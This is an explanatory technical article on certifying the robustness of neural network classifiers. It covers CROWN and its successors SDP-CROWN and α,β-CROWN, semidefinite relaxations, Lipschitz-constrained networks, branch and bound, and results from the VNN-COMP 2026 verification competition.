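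CROWN searches for the largest radius it can certify. At each radius it tries, it computes the bounds of every layer from scratch and checks whether the margin between the predicted class and one other class, the target, is provably positive. If so, it tries a larger radius, and if not, a smaller one, until the answer is precise enough. Each passing radius is proved separately, so a search that reports the last one to pass can't report a false certificate. The radius certified against every other class is the smallest one found over all targets.

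### Why the running time is of order m²n³

Suppose a network has m layers of n neurons each. To bound all the neurons of layer k, CROWN needs one row of coefficients per neuron, which together form an n×n matrix. Carrying these rows back through one affine map means multiplying this matrix by an n×n weight matrix, which takes n³ multiplications. Applying the slopes takes only n² more. Layer k has about k affine maps between it and the input, so bounding it takes about kn³ operations, and bounding every layer takes

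n³(1 + 2 + … + m) = n³·m(m + 1)/2,

which is of order m²n³. Classifying a single image takes about mn², so a certificate costs on the order of mn times as much, before counting the repetitions in the radius search.

The published times fit this count quite well. A network labelled 4×1024 has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and an output layer of ten scores. The first hidden layer needs no matrix products, the second needs one and the third needs two. That makes three large products, compared with one for a 3×1024 network. Zhang and colleagues measured 3.79 seconds per image for the 4×1024 network and 1.26 seconds for the 3×1024 network.

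### Results on ReLU networks

The networks in the experiments were fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before it. Zhang and colleagues took the ReLU networks from the Fast-Lin paper, along with the same 100 random test images and randomly chosen target classes. They skipped images that a network misclassified, and ran every method on one processor core. These are the mean ℓ2 radii for random targets:

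| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | CROWN's time per image | Nearest adversarial example found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×1024 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 8% | 0.13 s | 1.88 |
| MNIST 3×1024 | 0.439 | 0.508 | 16% | 1.26 s | 2.04 |
| MNIST 4×1024 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 3.8 s | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 5×2048 | 0.077 | 0.095 | 24% | 42.5 s | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 6×2048 | 0.041 | 0.052 | 27% | 71.5 s | 0.76 |
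| CIFAR-10 7×1024 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 26% | 21.8 s | 0.97 |

CROWN gave better bounds than Fast-Lin on every network, and the improvement was larger on the deeper ones. The gains were similar in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN needed less than twice as much computation as Fast-Lin, although on the 4×1024 network it took 2.1 times as long (Fast-Lin took 1.78 seconds).

The radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.228 spread evenly over an MNIST image changes each pixel by about two of the 256 grey levels. A radius of 0.075 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by a third of a level. A random target is also easier to certify against than the class with the second-highest score. Against that class, the 4×1024 network's mean radius falls to 0.196, and certifying against all nine other classes at once can't give a larger mean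 radius.

The last column of the table suggests that the certified radius shrinks with depth mostly because the bounds get looser. Between two and four layers, the certified radius on MNIST falls by two thirds, while the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the attack found hardly changes. This distance is 2.7 times the certified radius on the two-layer network and 13 times on the 7×1024 network. The true safe radius lies between the two numbers, so the table alone doesn't show how loose CROWN is. But every layer adds relaxation error, and *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, concludes that linear relaxations therefore cannot certify useful radii for networks of more than ten layers.

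The paper's appendix also contains a result less favorable to linear bounds. The crude method of multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a mean ℓ2 radius of 0.177 on the 4×1024 network, close to Fast-Lin's 0.189. When the target is the least likely class, the crude method gives 0.237, above Fast-Lin's 0.207 and close to CROWN's 0.251. This happens on only one of the six networks and only in the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the crude radius for the same network is about a thousandth of CROWN's.

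### Other activation functions

To compare activation functions, Zhang and colleagues trained other networks to about the same accuracy as the ReLU ones. On 3×1024 MNIST networks, the mean ℓ2 radius was 0.508 with ReLU, 0.445 with sigmoid, 0.303 with arctan and 0.273 with tanh. On 6×2048 CIFAR-10 networks, it was 0.052 with ReLU and 0.025 with both tanh and arctan. They left out sigmoid networks on CIFAR-10 because these were much less accurate. The smooth functions took about 20% more time than ReLU on the large CIFAR-10 networks.

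The smaller certified radius does not show that tanh networks are half as robust. It can mean that adversarial examples are closer or that the lines fit the curve less well, and the paper reports no attacks on the tanh networks that could distinguish the two. An appendix table also repeats the MNIST figures for tanh, sigmoid and arctan but labels the networks 4×1024 instead of 3×1024. If that label were right, the tanh network would have a larger certified radius than the ReLU network of the same depth, whose radius is 0.228. However, the running times fit the 3×1024 label better. The tanh network took 1.76 seconds per image, compared with 1.26 seconds for a three-layer ReLU network and 3.79 for a four-layer one.

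### The gap to exact answers

Exact radii are available only for much smaller networks. Weng and colleagues computed them with Reluplex, the complete solver of Katz and colleagues, for MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. Reluplex handles the ℓ∞ norm but not ℓ2, so these are ℓ∞ radii, again averaged over 100 images with random targets:

| Method | 2×20 network | 3×20 network |
|---|---|---|
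| Fast-Lin | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Linear programs for every neuron | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Exact (Reluplex) | 0.078 | 0.068 |
| Nearest adversarial example found | 0.081 | 0.081 |

Fast-Lin certified 40% of the exact radius on the first network and 34% on the second, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. The radius found by the attack was much closer to the exact radius than the certified one was. If the same is true of larger networks, the wide gaps between their attack and certified radii are also mostly due to loose certified bounds.

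Zhang and colleagues plot CROWN's results on small networks without printing the numbers, but the linear programs, which use both lower lines of each ReLU, give upper limits on them. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that CROWN is a greedy way of solving the same kind of relaxation, so with straight lines it can't do better than the exact solution. On these two networks, CROWN can therefore certify at most about 41% and 36% of the true ℓ∞ radius, whatever slopes it uses. Better slopes could help more in the ℓ2 norm, where Fast-Lin's mean radius for the 2×20 network is 0.628 and optimising over the full relaxation gives 0.918. Lyu, Ko and colleagues were among those who later tightened CROWN's certificates by optimising the lines, in *Fastened CROWN* (2019).

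Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute an ℓ1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. They prove this by encoding the set-cover problem as a network. The problem is to find the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element. Each set becomes an input, and each element becomes a ReLU neuron that detects whether some chosen set contains it. The output becomes positive only when the chosen sets cover every element, so the smallest adversarial change corresponds to the smallest cover. Approximating set cover within this factor was already known to be NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how large the gap between the certified and true radius is for a trained image classifier.

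### The effect of training

Nobody had trained the networks in these experiments to be certifiable, and training affects the certified radius far more than the choice between Fast-Lin and CROWN does. The instructions for the CROWN code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *CROWN*, include a run on a 3×1024 MNIST network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. With the least likely class as the target, CROWN certified a mean ℓ∞ radius of 0.219. The figure in the paper for the ordinary network of the same size is 0.028. Weng and colleagues report Fast-Lin radii of 0.201 and 0.024 for the same two kinds of network. Adversarial training increased the certified radius about eightfold, even though it uses no certified bounds. The certified radius is still below 0.3, the size of the attacks used in training.

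## SDP-CROWN and the looseness of CROWN over an ℓ2 ball

CROWN uses the dual norm to treat an ℓ2 ball exactly at the input, but the lines that replace the ReLUs are less exact. CROWN fits these lines to each neuron's pre-activation interval separately, so they must be valid for every combination of values within those intervals. Most of these combinations are impossible over an ℓ2 ball. For example, if a change of length ε moves one coordinate by the full ε, no other coordinate can move.

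The mismatch grows with the number of dimensions. The smallest box around a ball of radius ε in n dimensions has corners at distance ε√n from the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that distance is about 55 times the radius of the ball.

### A sum of ReLUs

The loss is easy to calculate for ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ) over the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around 0. This sum is largest when every coordinate equals ε/√n, so its maximum is n · ε/√n = ε√n.

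CROWN only uses the fact that each xᵢ lies in [−ε, ε], so the upper line for each ReLU is 0.5xᵢ + 0.5ε. Adding the n lines gives

0.5(x₁ + … + xₙ) + 0.5nε.

By the dual norm, the first term is at most 0.5ε√n, so CROWN's upper bound is ε(n + √n)/2.

| n | Intervals | CROWN | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4ε | 3ε | 2ε |
| 100 | 100ε | 55ε | 10ε |
| 10,000 | 10,000ε | 5,050ε | 100ε |

CROWN's bound is too high by a factor of (√n + 1)/2. At the true maximum for n = 100, every coordinate is 0.1ε, so each ReLU outputs 0.1ε, but its upper line gives 0.55ε. The line touches the ReLU only at −ε and ε, and at most one coordinate can equal −ε or ε at a time.

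Optimising the slopes doesn't help, because this bound uses only the upper lines, and any other valid upper line, applied to all n neurons, would loosen the bound. Over the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, by contrast, all coordinates can reach ε together, so the true maximum is nε, which equals CROWN's bound.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation keeps the coupling between neurons by treating the squares of their values as extra variables. The version in *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes each pre-activation as x = u − v, where u and v are nonnegative and at least one of them is zero, so that u = ReLU(x). It then introduces variables U and V to stand for u² and v², and requires the symmetric matrix M with rows (1, u, v), (u, U, 0) and (v, 0, V) to be positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. This implies that U ≥ u² and V ≥ v².

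For a ball around 0, the limit on the length of x becomes

U₁ + V₁ + … + Uₙ + Vₙ ≤ ε²,

which is a single budget for all the neurons. In the example, it implies that u₁² + … + uₙ² is at most ε². The sum of the uᵢ is then at most ε√n, so the relaxation gives the exact answer.

Semidefinite programs are slow to solve for a whole network. They usually have to optimise a dense matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons, and the time grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and hardware. Some researchers have instead made the relaxation tighter. For example, *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, by Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, combines it with a search over separate cases that can close the remaining gap completely. Work on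 reducing the computation also continues. *(DNN)^2* (2026) proposes relaxations that replace the large matrix with a product of smaller ones.

### The SDP-CROWN bound

SDP-CROWN uses a semidefinite relaxation only to derive a formula. The verifier evaluates the formula and never solves a semidefinite program.

When CROWN's backward pass reaches a layer of ReLUs, it has a coefficient cᵢ for each neuron's output. It needs slopes gᵢ and an offset h such that

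c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h

for all pre-activations x that can occur. Suppose these lie in a ball of radius ρ around a point x̂. The main theorem states that for any slopes g and any λ > 0, the following offset is valid:

h = −½ (λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ),

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

Both norms are ℓ2 norms. Chiu and colleagues obtain the formula from the dual of the semidefinite program, but it also has an elementary proof:

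1. Inside the ball, ‖x − x̂‖² − ρ² is at most 0. Adding λ/2 times this quantity to c·ReLU(x) − g·x therefore never increases it, and a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the old one.
2. A squared length is a sum of squares, so the new expression splits into one term per coordinate plus the constant λ(‖x̂‖² − ρ²)/2. Each term has its own minimum, which doesn't depend on the other coordinates.
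3. For xᵢ ≥ 0, the term is (cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ)xᵢ + λxᵢ²/2. For xᵢ ≤ 0, it is (gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ)|xᵢ| + λxᵢ²/2. The smaller of the two minima is −φᵢ²/(2λ).
4. Adding these minima to the constant gives h.

The neurons of a layer share one λ, so the method adds one parameter per layer, while a full semidefinite relaxation adds about n². An optimiser can adjust λ by gradient ascent and stop at any point, because every positive λ gives a sound bound.

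If the ball is centred at 0, the best λ gives

h = −ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂,

with the minimum taken separately for each neuron. An upper bound on the sum of ReLUs is a lower bound on its negative, so every cᵢ is −1 and CROWN's slopes are −0.5. Each entry of the vector is then −0.5, and its ℓ2 norm is 0.5√n. For n = 100, the offset shrinks from 50ε to 5ε. The linear part contributes another 5ε, so SDP-CROWN's bound is 10ε, which is exact.

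A second theorem shows that for a ball centred at 0, no better offset exists for the given slopes. CROWN's own offset uses the ℓ1 norm of the same vector instead of the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm is at least as large as the ℓ2 norm and at most √n times as large, so SDP-CROWN improves the offset by a factor of at most √n. If only one entry is nonzero, there is no improvement. (One passage of the paper describes the factor as at least √n, but the theorem gives √n as the maximum.)

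When the ball's center is away from 0, the formula can give a looser bound than CROWN. For a single neuron with pre-activations in [−1, 3] and c = −1, CROWN's slope and offset are both −0.75. With the same slope, the formula's best offset is −0.875. An extension in the paper's appendix adds each neuron's own interval as a constraint, which restores the offset to −0.75 in this case.

### Balls for the deeper layers

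Applying the formula to a deeper network requires a ball that contains the pre-activations of each layer. Its centre can be the values the network computes for the original image. (The paper's printed formula for this centre leaves out the ReLUs, which would not give a valid ball in general.) For the radius, Chiu and colleagues multiply ε by the spectral norms of all the weight matrices up to that layer. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two points, so the ball remains valid from layer to layer.

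SDP-CROWN replaces the offset at each layer and otherwise uses the same backward pass as α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of the lower lines. SDP-CROWN optimises these slopes and the λ values together for 300 steps.

### Results on networks with small norms

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on three MNIST and six CIFAR-10 networks, using 200 test images for each. They had retrained all nine with a penalty on the spectral norms to give them useful ℓ2 robustness to certify. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The second column gives the percentage still classified correctly under a projected gradient attack, which is an upper limit on the certified accuracy of any sound verifier. β-CROWN extends α-CROWN by dividing the problem into cases in which particular ReLUs are on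 or off, here for up to 300 seconds per image. The last column uses only the product of the spectral norms.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 1.5 (1.2 s) | 36 | 29 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 (12 s) | 0 (17 s) | 16 | 77.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 84 | 79.5 (88 s) | 0 (66 s) | 0 | 77 |
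| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 55.5 | 49 (12 s) | 7.5 (3.8 s) | 20 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 59.5 | 49.5 (16 s) | 0 (8.7 s) | 3 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | 2.5 (47 s) | 5 | 47.5 |

SDP-CROWN performs far better than α-CROWN and takes moderately more time. The last network has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for a conventional semidefinite verifier. Splitting into cases helps β-CROWN little on the large networks, probably because too many neurons are unstable.

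However, the product of norms also beats α-CROWN on all nine networks, largely because training kept the norms small, and it takes about a second or less to compute. SDP-CROWN improves on this baseline by 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points.

The MNIST MLP, a small fully connected network, is the only one on which the full semidefinite method finished in reasonable time. The method certified 53% of the images, almost all of those the attack failed to break, but took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN certified only 32.5%, which doesn't support the paper's claim that SDP-CROWN's tightness approaches that of semidefinite methods. Linear programs with the tightest intermediate bounds they could compute certified only 9%, which suggests that tighter linear bounds on individual neurons would not have been enough.

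### Networks with large norms

Ordinary training doesn't keep spectral norms small. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an ordinary MNIST network whose norms multiply to 1,132, so an input ball of radius 0.15 would grow to a radius of 170 by the output. A weight matrix generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, long in some directions and narrow in others. SDP-CROWN encloses that ellipsoid in a ball, or in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, and both can be much too wide in the narrow directions.

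The 2026 method keeps the tilted ellipsoid. It describes the possible pre-activations as Wx + b, with x in the region already found for the previous layer, and requires the linear bound to hold only there. This requires a large matrix to be positive semidefinite, which would again take a lot of computation to enforce exactly. The method instead enforces a stricter condition that is easy to check. After rescaling, each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In a convolutional layer, each output depends on only a small patch of the image, so most entries of the matrix are zero and the program computes only the others.

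The method also optimises the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. This tightens the bound for the two-neuron network certified by hand, whose pre-activations fill a disc of radius 5 around (6, 0). With CROWN's slopes of 1 and −0.5, the best λ in the SDP-CROWN formula is 0.1 and the offset is −2.5, the same as CROWN's, so the lower bound on the output stays at 0.91. With both slopes set to 0 and λ = √0.08 ≈ 0.28, the offset is −1.07. Adding the output bias of 3 gives a lower bound of 1.93, the true minimum. Bounding both neurons jointly can therefore give the true minimum without treating the ReLU's on and off cases separately.

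These are the certified accuracies on four networks trained without a penalty on the norms, again for 200 images each:

| Training and ℓ2 radius | Attack | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with case splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.15 | 98 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.25 | 98.5 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 75.5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
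| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 32/255 | 63.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |

The product of norms certifies nothing on any of the four networks. The original SDP-CROWN still certifies more than α-CROWN, which certifies at most 5%, but it certifies less than β-CROWN on the last network. The new method takes 4 to 25 seconds per image, or 7 to 49 with case splitting. It currently supports only ReLU networks, and these four are small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers each.

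### Networks built for a Lipschitz certificate

The main deterministic alternative is to design the network so that the product of norms is itself a good bound. A function F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. If F gives the class scores, the prediction cannot change within the radius

(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2·L).

The √2 is the length of the vector (1, −1), whose dot product with two scores is their difference. With L = 1, a difference of 0.2 between the top two scores certifies a radius of about 0.141, or 36/255. Once L is known, a certificate needs only one ordinary pass through the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say in *Lipschitz Thinking* that no currently known method gives such a guarantee with less computation.

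For most networks, the product of norms is a pessimistic L, because a network reaches it only if consecutive layers stretch the same direction most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector. A network built from them, with activation functions that never increase distances, has L = 1. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to train such a network. A penalty can push the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Alternatively, a formula can turn unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal matrix, or the optimiser can be restricted to orthogonal matrices.

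Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take the last approach. They also replace convolutions with a simpler operation that shifts some of the channels by one pixel. They prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, the only convolutions that preserve all distances are such shifts, with or without a change of sign. The design scales to two billion parameters. The best certified accuracies at the standard radii are:

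| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The CIFAR networks have 512 million parameters and were trained with extra synthetic images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for an ℓ2 radius of 1. It has an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

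No CROWN-type result in this section comes close to this on CIFAR-10. The 2026 verifier certifies 49% at the slightly smaller radius of 32/255, on a network with about 215,000 parameters. In line with this, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the leading approaches for ℓ2 perturbations. But such rankings compare networks and certificates together, and the difference in network size alone makes it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the verifier.

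Lipschitz networks have to be trained with the constraint, so the method can't give useful certificates for most existing networks. The constraint can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In the SDP-CROWN experiments, one small CIFAR-10 architecture has an accuracy of 62% when trained for small norms and 80.5% after ordinary training. On MNIST, the corresponding figures for another architecture are 87.5% and 98.5%. With case splitting, the 2026 verifier certifies 84.5% of images for the small-norm MNIST network at radius 0.3, and 96.5% for the adversarially trained one at radius 0.25. The radii differ a little, but a better verifier seems to make the norm penalty unnecessary for a network this small.

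The constraint also limits which architectures can be used. The standard attention layers in transformers multiply functions of the input together and have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Robustness in the ℓ2 norm carries over only partly to other norms. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 with a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Its accuracy is 81.6% without an attack and 21.0% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Networks trained with interval bounds for that ℓ∞ radius have a certified accuracy of about 35%, but their accuracy without an attack is only about 50%.

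## α,β-CROWN and the verification competition

α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier built around CROWN's backward pass. It runs the pass many times, with better lines and on smaller and smaller parts of the problem, until it has a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time. α-CROWN improves the lines, and β-CROWN computes bounds for the parts.

### Improving the slopes by gradient ascent

An unstable ReLU has a valid lower line for every slope between 0 and 1, so a verifier can adjust the slopes. α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* introduced, starts with an initial slope for each neuron and calculates how a small change in each slope would affect the lower bound. It then moves every slope in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves the permitted range, α-CROWN sets it to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but α-CROWN keeps the weights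 fixed and adjusts only the slopes.

Every slope the search tries is within the permitted range, so every bound it produces is valid, even if the search never finds the best slopes. The program can stop at any step and keep the highest bound so far.

The hidden neurons of the network certified by hand show the effect. Over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, y₁ lies in [1, 11] and y₂ lies in [−5, 5]. Suppose the output is now

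g = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂).

Both weights are positive, so a lower bound uses the lower line of the second ReLU. With slope a, the bound is the minimum of y₁ + a·y₂ over the ball, which is 6 − 5√(1 + a²). CROWN's rule breaks the tie in favour of slope 1. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 then gives:

| Steps | Slope a | Lower bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.07 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
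| 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

A single step is enough to prove that g is positive. As the slope approaches 0, the bound approaches 1, which is the true minimum.

In a deeper network, the slopes in early layers also affect the pre-activation bounds of later layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a description by α,β-CROWN's developers, who say that they optimise the intermediate and final bounds together. This takes more computation than optimising the final bound alone, but narrower pre-activation bounds bring the upper lines closer to the ReLUs.

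### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Better slopes can't tighten the bound where the sign rule gives the upper line, as it did for the lower bound of 0.91 in the original hand-worked network.

The upper line and the lower lines of slope 0 and slope 1 form a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A method that relaxes each neuron separately, knowing only the range of its pre-activation, therefore can't use a tighter convex region than the triangle.

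*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, measured how much this restriction weakens verification. They put the existing verifiers based on linear programs into a common framework, then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for MNIST and CIFAR networks, some trained normally and some trained to be robust. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between the radii that fast verifiers certify and those at which a projected gradient attack succeeds. Salman and colleagues concluded that this whole class of methods faces an inherent barrier. Weng and colleagues' exact results on small networks also suggest that most of the gap comes from the relaxation rather than the attack.

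*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a relaxation that gets past the barrier while still treating neurons individually. It describes a neuron's output in terms of each of its inputs separately, while the triangle uses only their weighted sum. A fast propagation algorithm based on this relaxation gave better results than the best possible algorithm restricted to triangles. SDP-CROWN gets past the barrier for ℓ2 balls by bounding the neurons of a layer jointly. α,β-CROWN relies mainly on splitting the problem into cases.

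### Branch and bound

At radius 1.2, CROWN fails to certify the original network, f = ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂) + 3. Its lower bound is 9 − 8.09 × 1.2 ≈ −0.71. The first ReLU is still always on, so the only error comes from the second one. Branch and bound removes this error by considering the two states of that ReLU separately, as the hand calculation of the true minimum did:

- Where y₂ ≤ 0, f is at least 3.
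- Where y₂ ≥ 0, f is at least 9 − 1.2√50 ≈ 0.51.

Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover the whole ball, so f is positive throughout.

In a larger network, one split is rarely enough. The verifier computes a bound for each case and discards those with a positive bound. For each remaining case, it picks another unstable neuron and splits again. Meanwhile, it can search for counterexamples, and a single valid one disproves the property.

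The number of cases can double with each round because fixing one neuron usually leaves others unstable. If neither of the first two cases has a positive bound, splitting a second neuron in both makes four. Splitting k neurons produces up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and a billion for 30. Tighter bounds save time by proving cases early. Proving a case after 5 of 30 splits avoids up to 2²⁵ later cases, or about 34 million.

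Some combinations of on and off may also be impossible. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line in the input plane. Ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces, so at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations for ten neurons can occur. With an image of 3,072 values as input, all 1,024 can occur. For networks with few inputs, splitting the range of an input can therefore be better than splitting a neuron. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can split the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

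### Adding the splits to the bound

CROWN's backward pass minimises a linear expression over the entire input ball. After a split, only part of the ball is relevant, and ignoring this can make the bound worse than it was before the split.

This happens for g, the sum of the two ReLUs. Without a split, α-CROWN gets a lower bound of 1. In the case y₂ ≥ 0, g equals y₁ + y₂, whose minimum over the whole ball is −1.07. But y₂ is about −3.54 at that minimum, so the point doesn't belong to this case.

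One could add the constraint y₂ ≥ 0 and solve a linear or convex program, but doing this for thousands of cases is slow. β-CROWN uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that turns the constraint into a term of the expression. Where y₂ ≥ 0, subtracting β·y₂ can only lower the value, so

g ≥ y₁ + y₂ − β·y₂ = y₁ + (1 − β)y₂.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole ball is therefore a valid lower bound on g in this case. It equals 6 − 5√(1 + (1 − β)²):

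| β | Lower bound on g where y₂ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1.07 |

The bound is exact when β = 1. A poor choice of β loosens the bound but never makes it invalid. For the opposite case, y₂ ≤ 0, β-CROWN adds β·y₂ instead of subtracting it.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) extends this to splits in any layer. When the backward pass reaches a split neuron, it adds β to the neuron's coefficient or subtracts it, then continues towards the input. Each pass therefore takes barely longer than an ordinary CROWN pass, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. Gradient ascent adjusts the β multipliers together with the slopes.

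Impossible cases need no special treatment. In the ball of radius 1, y₁ is at least 1, so the case y₁ ≤ 0 is impossible. If the verifier considered it anyway, the added term β·y₁ would be at least β everywhere in the ball. Increasing β would raise the bound without limit, so the verifier would soon discard the case.

If every ReLU in a case has a fixed state, the network is affine and the split constraints are linear, so the best multipliers give the exact minimum for that case. This makes the method complete in exact arithmetic, although it may have to examine exponentially many cases. *Beta-CROWN* also recommends stopping the method early and using it as an incomplete verifier, since the lowest bound among the remaining cases is valid for the whole ball.

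### Cutting planes

Branch and bound can prove the same fact repeatedly in different branches. Cutting planes reduce this waste by adding constraints that link several neurons.

Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 if two particular neurons are on and 0 if they are off. Suppose the verifier has already proved that no counterexample has both neurons on. Every remaining counterexample must then satisfy

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.

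In branches where the verifier has not split these neurons, the relaxed problem allows z₁ and z₂ to take fractional values, such as 0.8 each. The new inequality excludes that combination. It removes some feasible points from the relaxed problem but no counterexamples, so the bound can improve and remain sound.

α,β-CROWN has two components for this. GCP-CROWN adds general cutting planes to the backward pass through further multipliers, and BICCOS derives new ones from cases that branch and bound has already settled. For some small networks, α,β-CROWN instead computes tight pre-activation bounds and passes the whole problem to a mixed-integer programming solver. Another component, GenBaB, extends branch and bound to functions other than ReLU. A sigmoid has no on and off states, but splitting its input range gives shorter intervals on which straight lines fit more closely.

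### How VNN-COMP works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. α,β-CROWN won the award for the highest score in 2021 and came first again in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition grew to eleven teams, with thirteen programs, and 30 benchmarks.

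An instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Participants and other researchers propose benchmarks, and the regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for. In 2026 this track had 24 benchmarks, with 12 to 1,080 instances each and 3,373 in total. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

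Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits for its instances. The rules cap the total at six hours per benchmark, though Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks that exceeded the cap. The limit was 20 seconds for each sentence classification instance, 100 seconds for many image classification instances, and 480 seconds for traffic-sign instances. The organisers ran all programs on cloud computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN ran on one with 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

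A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect answer, and scores zero for no answer. There is no bonus for speed. The best program on each benchmark receives 100, and the others receive scores in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

### The 2026 results

| Program | Score out of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples |
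|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, and all the instances of 13 benchmarks. It also solved all 245 instances of the extended track, which contains the less popular benchmarks. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used for Reluplex, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. α,β-CROWN solved all 186 of these instances within the limit of 116 seconds, many of them in about two seconds.

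The runner-up, Vibecheck, was only 65 points behind. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines several known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, with its own branch-and-bound solver.

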